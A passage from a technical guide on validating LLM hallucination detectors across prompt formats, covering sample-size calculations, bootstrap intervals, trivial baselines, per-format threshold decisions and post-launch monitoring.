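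Recall on the persistent errors can also fall because the new prompt has shifted all the scores. To check for this, the team can calculate AUROC under each prompt, using only the questions that are right under both or wrong under both. If AUROC is unchanged, a new threshold should recover the lost recall. If it has fallen, the detector has become worse at ranking the same questions.

A question in the "wrong under both" group may have two different wrong answers. The model might name *The Indian Fighter* under one prompt and another film under the other, and the second mistake could be easier or harder to detect. If there are enough cases, repeating the comparison on only the questions where the wrong answer stayed the same is worthwhile. The model is also likely to be more confident in persistent errors than in most others, so recall on them shouldn't be used to estimate overall recall.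 When the model samples its answers at random, some questions will change groups even if the prompt stays the same, and the repeat run of the current prompt measures how many.

The fixed and newly broken groups are a good place to look for grading mistakes, because they contain exactly the questions whose grades changed. This example has 275 such questions, few enough to check by hand.

### How many answers the test needs

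Recall depends only on the wrong answers, which are usually in the minority. For a true recall $r$ and a 95% margin of $m$ either way, the number of wrong answers needed is

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,r(1-r)}{m^2}.$$

With $r=0.6$ and $m=0.05$, this gives 369. Dividing by the error rate gives the total number of answers to label in each format.

| Margin | Wrong answers | Total at a 30% error rate | Total at 15% | Total at 5% |
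|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 93 | 310 | 620 | 1,860 |
| ±5 points | 369 | 1,230 | 2,460 | 7,380 |
| ±3 points | 1,025 | 3,420 | 6,830 | 20,500 |

Six formats with a 15% error rate and a 5-point margin therefore require nearly 15,000 answers. Computing time depends on the detector. Li and colleagues timed their detectors on one GPU with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Semantic entropy took 444 seconds per 100 answers, including five extra samples per answer, while perplexity took 4.5 seconds. At those speeds, the 2,460 answers for one format would take about three hours with semantic entropy and under two minutes with perplexity.

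A team can label fewer answers by choosing questions that the model often gets wrong. This works for comparing formats, but the detector's recall on these questions may differ from its recall in ordinary use.

The team also has to set the minimum recall well below the recall it expects. Suppose a detector passes on a format only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its recall is above 55%. With 369 wrong answers, a detector with a true recall of 60% would pass only about half the time. If the minimum were 50%, it would pass about 97% of the time.

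A bootstrap over questions gives a 95% confidence interval for AUROC and for differences between formats. The team draws as many questions as the test contains, with replacement, keeping all the replies to each question together, and recalculates the result. It repeats both steps a few thousand times and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

Keeping paired replies together makes comparisons more precise. Suppose the weaker detector in the example flags 45 of the 300 persistent errors only under the direct prompt and 15 only under the step-by-step prompt. Its recall on these errors is then 10 points lower under the step-by-step prompt, with an interval of about 5 to 15 points. Treating the two sets of replies as unrelated would widen the interval to about 2 to 18 points.

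Claims from the same long reply are not independent, so the test needs more of them. If each reply contributes six wrong claims and the detector's verdicts on them have a correlation of 0.3, the required number of wrong claims rises by a factor of 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5, from 369 to about 920.

The worst of several formats will look somewhat worse than it is. If six formats each had a true recall of 60% and 369 wrong answers, the lowest measured recall would be about 57% on average. The team should therefore look at the worst format's interval as well as its score.

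### Trivial baselines

Each format also needs a comparison between the detector and scores that ignore the answer's meaning, such as the reply's length and the position of the answer span. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, the baseline was the position of an object's first token divided by the length of the caption. Averaged over six models, this baseline had an AUROC of 0.805. SVAR, the best of the five detectors that use the models' internal signals, had 0.813, and three of the five did worse than the baseline.

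The researchers also tested whether the detectors relied on an object's position in the text. They deleted all the sentences before the object and recalculated its score, then did the same after replacing those sentences with generic ones of similar length. Deleting the sentences changes both the meaning of the preceding text and the object's position, whereas replacing them changes mostly the meaning. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, they attributed about 93% of the fall in SVAR's score and 98% of the fall in PAS's to position.

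The same test works on text if neutral sentences are added before an answer. If the answer's hallucination score rises, the score may depend on the answer's position. The result is harder to interpret for detectors based on token probabilities, because any change in the preceding text can affect how likely the answer is.

### Deciding what to do with each format

The following invented results are for one frozen detector tested on 2,500 questions, with 95% intervals in brackets. The team requires the whole interval to be above 50% for recall and below 15% for the false-alarm rate. The AUROC must also be clearly above that of the best trivial baseline.

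| Format | Wrong answers | Recall | False-alarm rate | AUROC | Baseline AUROC | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current prompt | 500 | 60% (56–64) | 10% (9–11) | 0.86 | 0.60 | Accept |
| Rewording | 490 | 58% (54–62) | 10% (9–11) | 0.85 | 0.60 | Accept |
| JSON | 525 | 23% (19–27) | 1% (1–2) | 0.86 | 0.57 | Recalibrate |
| Step by step | 375 | 50% (45–55) | 10% (9–11) | 0.82 | 0.66 | Recalibrate |
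| Paragraph | 600 | 23% (20–26) | 12% (11–13) | 0.62 | 0.64 | Reject |
| Bulleted list (held out) | 450 | 38% (34–42) | 6% (5–7) | 0.81 | 0.61 | Recalibrate |

The detector has the same recall on JSON replies and paragraphs, but the two formats need different fixes. The detector still ranks JSON replies well, so a lower threshold would bring recall back to about 60% with 10% false alarms. For paragraphs, a threshold that flagged 15% of correct answers would catch only about 27% of the errors, assuming roughly normal scores. Using length alone would do slightly better, so the application needs another check for paragraphs.

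For the step-by-step format, lowering the threshold until the detector flags 13% of correct answers should raise recall to about 56%, which would only just meet both limits. The team should accept a recalibrated format only if the new threshold meets both limits on questions that the team did not use to set it.

The average recall over the six formats is 42%, which describes none of them well. If the application could not tell the formats apart, the team could promise only the recall of the worst one.

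The bulleted list result shows that recall could drop by 22 points unnoticed if someone introduced a new format without telling the team responsible for the detector. The team can now set a threshold for bulleted lists too, but it will then need a different held-out format for its next test. With enough formats, it can also set the threshold on all but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each format.

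### Using a public benchmark

OpenHalDet can't replace this test because it doesn't include the same questions in two formats. But Li and colleagues' practice of giving every detector the same stored replies and samples is worth copying.

The detectors that need training use part of the dataset that also supplies the test answers. Their results therefore apply to probes refitted after a prompt change, not to probes left unchanged. At least one detector also adapts to the format. When a reply to a multiple-choice question is just a letter, the SelfCheckGPT-NLI code replaces it with the text of the option before comparing samples. An application would have to do the same to get similar results.

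None of the benchmark's metrics uses a threshold carried over from another format. The bootstrap also uses the full test set to set the direction of each score, following the same rule as the main results. This can hide a reversed detector.

Some of the test sets are far too small to support a decision about deployment. With 33 answers on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, perplexity has an AUROC of 0.526 with an interval of 0.296 to 0.774. With 1,964 answers on TriviaQA, the interval narrows to 0.813 to 0.849. These intervals exclude variation from generating the answers again, relabelling them or refitting the detector.

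The HotpotQA column for Qwen3-8B may depend on even fewer answers. Self-evaluation has an AUROC of 0.969 there, but all 17 AUROCs in the column are multiples of 1/128. A test set with eight wrong and eight correct answers would produce this pattern, because it has 64 pairs of a wrong and a correct answer, and AUROC counts ties as half.

The code could still save a team a lot of work. It stores the instruction separately from the question, so adding a second instruction for the same questions should be fairly easy. It also saves the full prompt with each reply, which matters because Llama and Qwen use different chat templates that turn the same content into different text. Li and colleagues say the benchmark doesn't certify detectors for high-stakes use, which would need validation on the task itself, human review and monitoring.

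A team that buys a detector should ask which models, formats and reply lengths the vendor validated it on, and whether it cuts off long input. The team can then run the same test on its own prompts, since measuring recall and false-alarm rates requires only the detector's output.

### Monitoring after launch

After launch, the team has a score for every reply but correctness labels for very few. For each format, it can track the distribution of scores, the share of replies flagged, the share returned as "not validated", and reply length. With 1,000 replies a day and a usual flag rate of 20%, chance moves the daily rate by about 2.5 points either way, so a fall to 15% would be visible within a day.

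A steady flag rate is weak evidence that a detector still works after a prompt change. Suppose a new prompt raises the error rate from 20% to 25% and lowers recall from 60% to 50%, while the false-alarm rate stays at 10%. The detector still flags 20% of replies, because 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.2, but it now misses 125 errors per 1,000 replies instead of 80.

Reviewing only the flagged replies would not reveal this problem, because the share of flags that are justified rises slightly, from 60% to 62.5%. Among the unflagged replies, the share of wrong answers rises from 10% to about 16%. People therefore need to label a random sample of unflagged replies in each format. User complaints are a poor substitute because users often don't notice fluent errors.

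Labels from both groups also give an estimate of recall in live use. If the detector flags a share $f$ of replies, and the share of wrong answers is $p_1$ among flagged replies and $p_0$ among the rest, then

$$\text{recall}=\frac{f\,p_1}{f\,p_1+(1-f)\,p_0}.$$

Before the change, the detector's recall is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.08), or 60%. Labelling 200 flagged and 400 unflagged replies would give a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

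The detector needs a new test, without waiting for monitoring to detect a problem, whenever the team edits the prompt or JSON schema, changes the reasoning setting or length limit, or switches to a new version of the model or of any other model the detector uses. Repeating the full test after every small edit would be too expensive, so the team can start with about 300 questions. At a 20% error rate, these should produce around 60 errors and give a margin of error of about 12 points on recall. That is enough to detect a failure as large as the one for JSON, but not a drop from 60% to 55%. The full test is necessary if the small test shows a large drop, or if the length of the replies or the position of the answer has changed.

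The provider of a hosted model may change it even when the application stays the same, so the small test should also run on a schedule. Before switching to a new prompt, the team can send a sample of live questions to both the old and new prompts and show users only the old prompt's replies. This compares the two prompts on the same real questions, while the old prompt and its threshold stay in use until the new ones pass.
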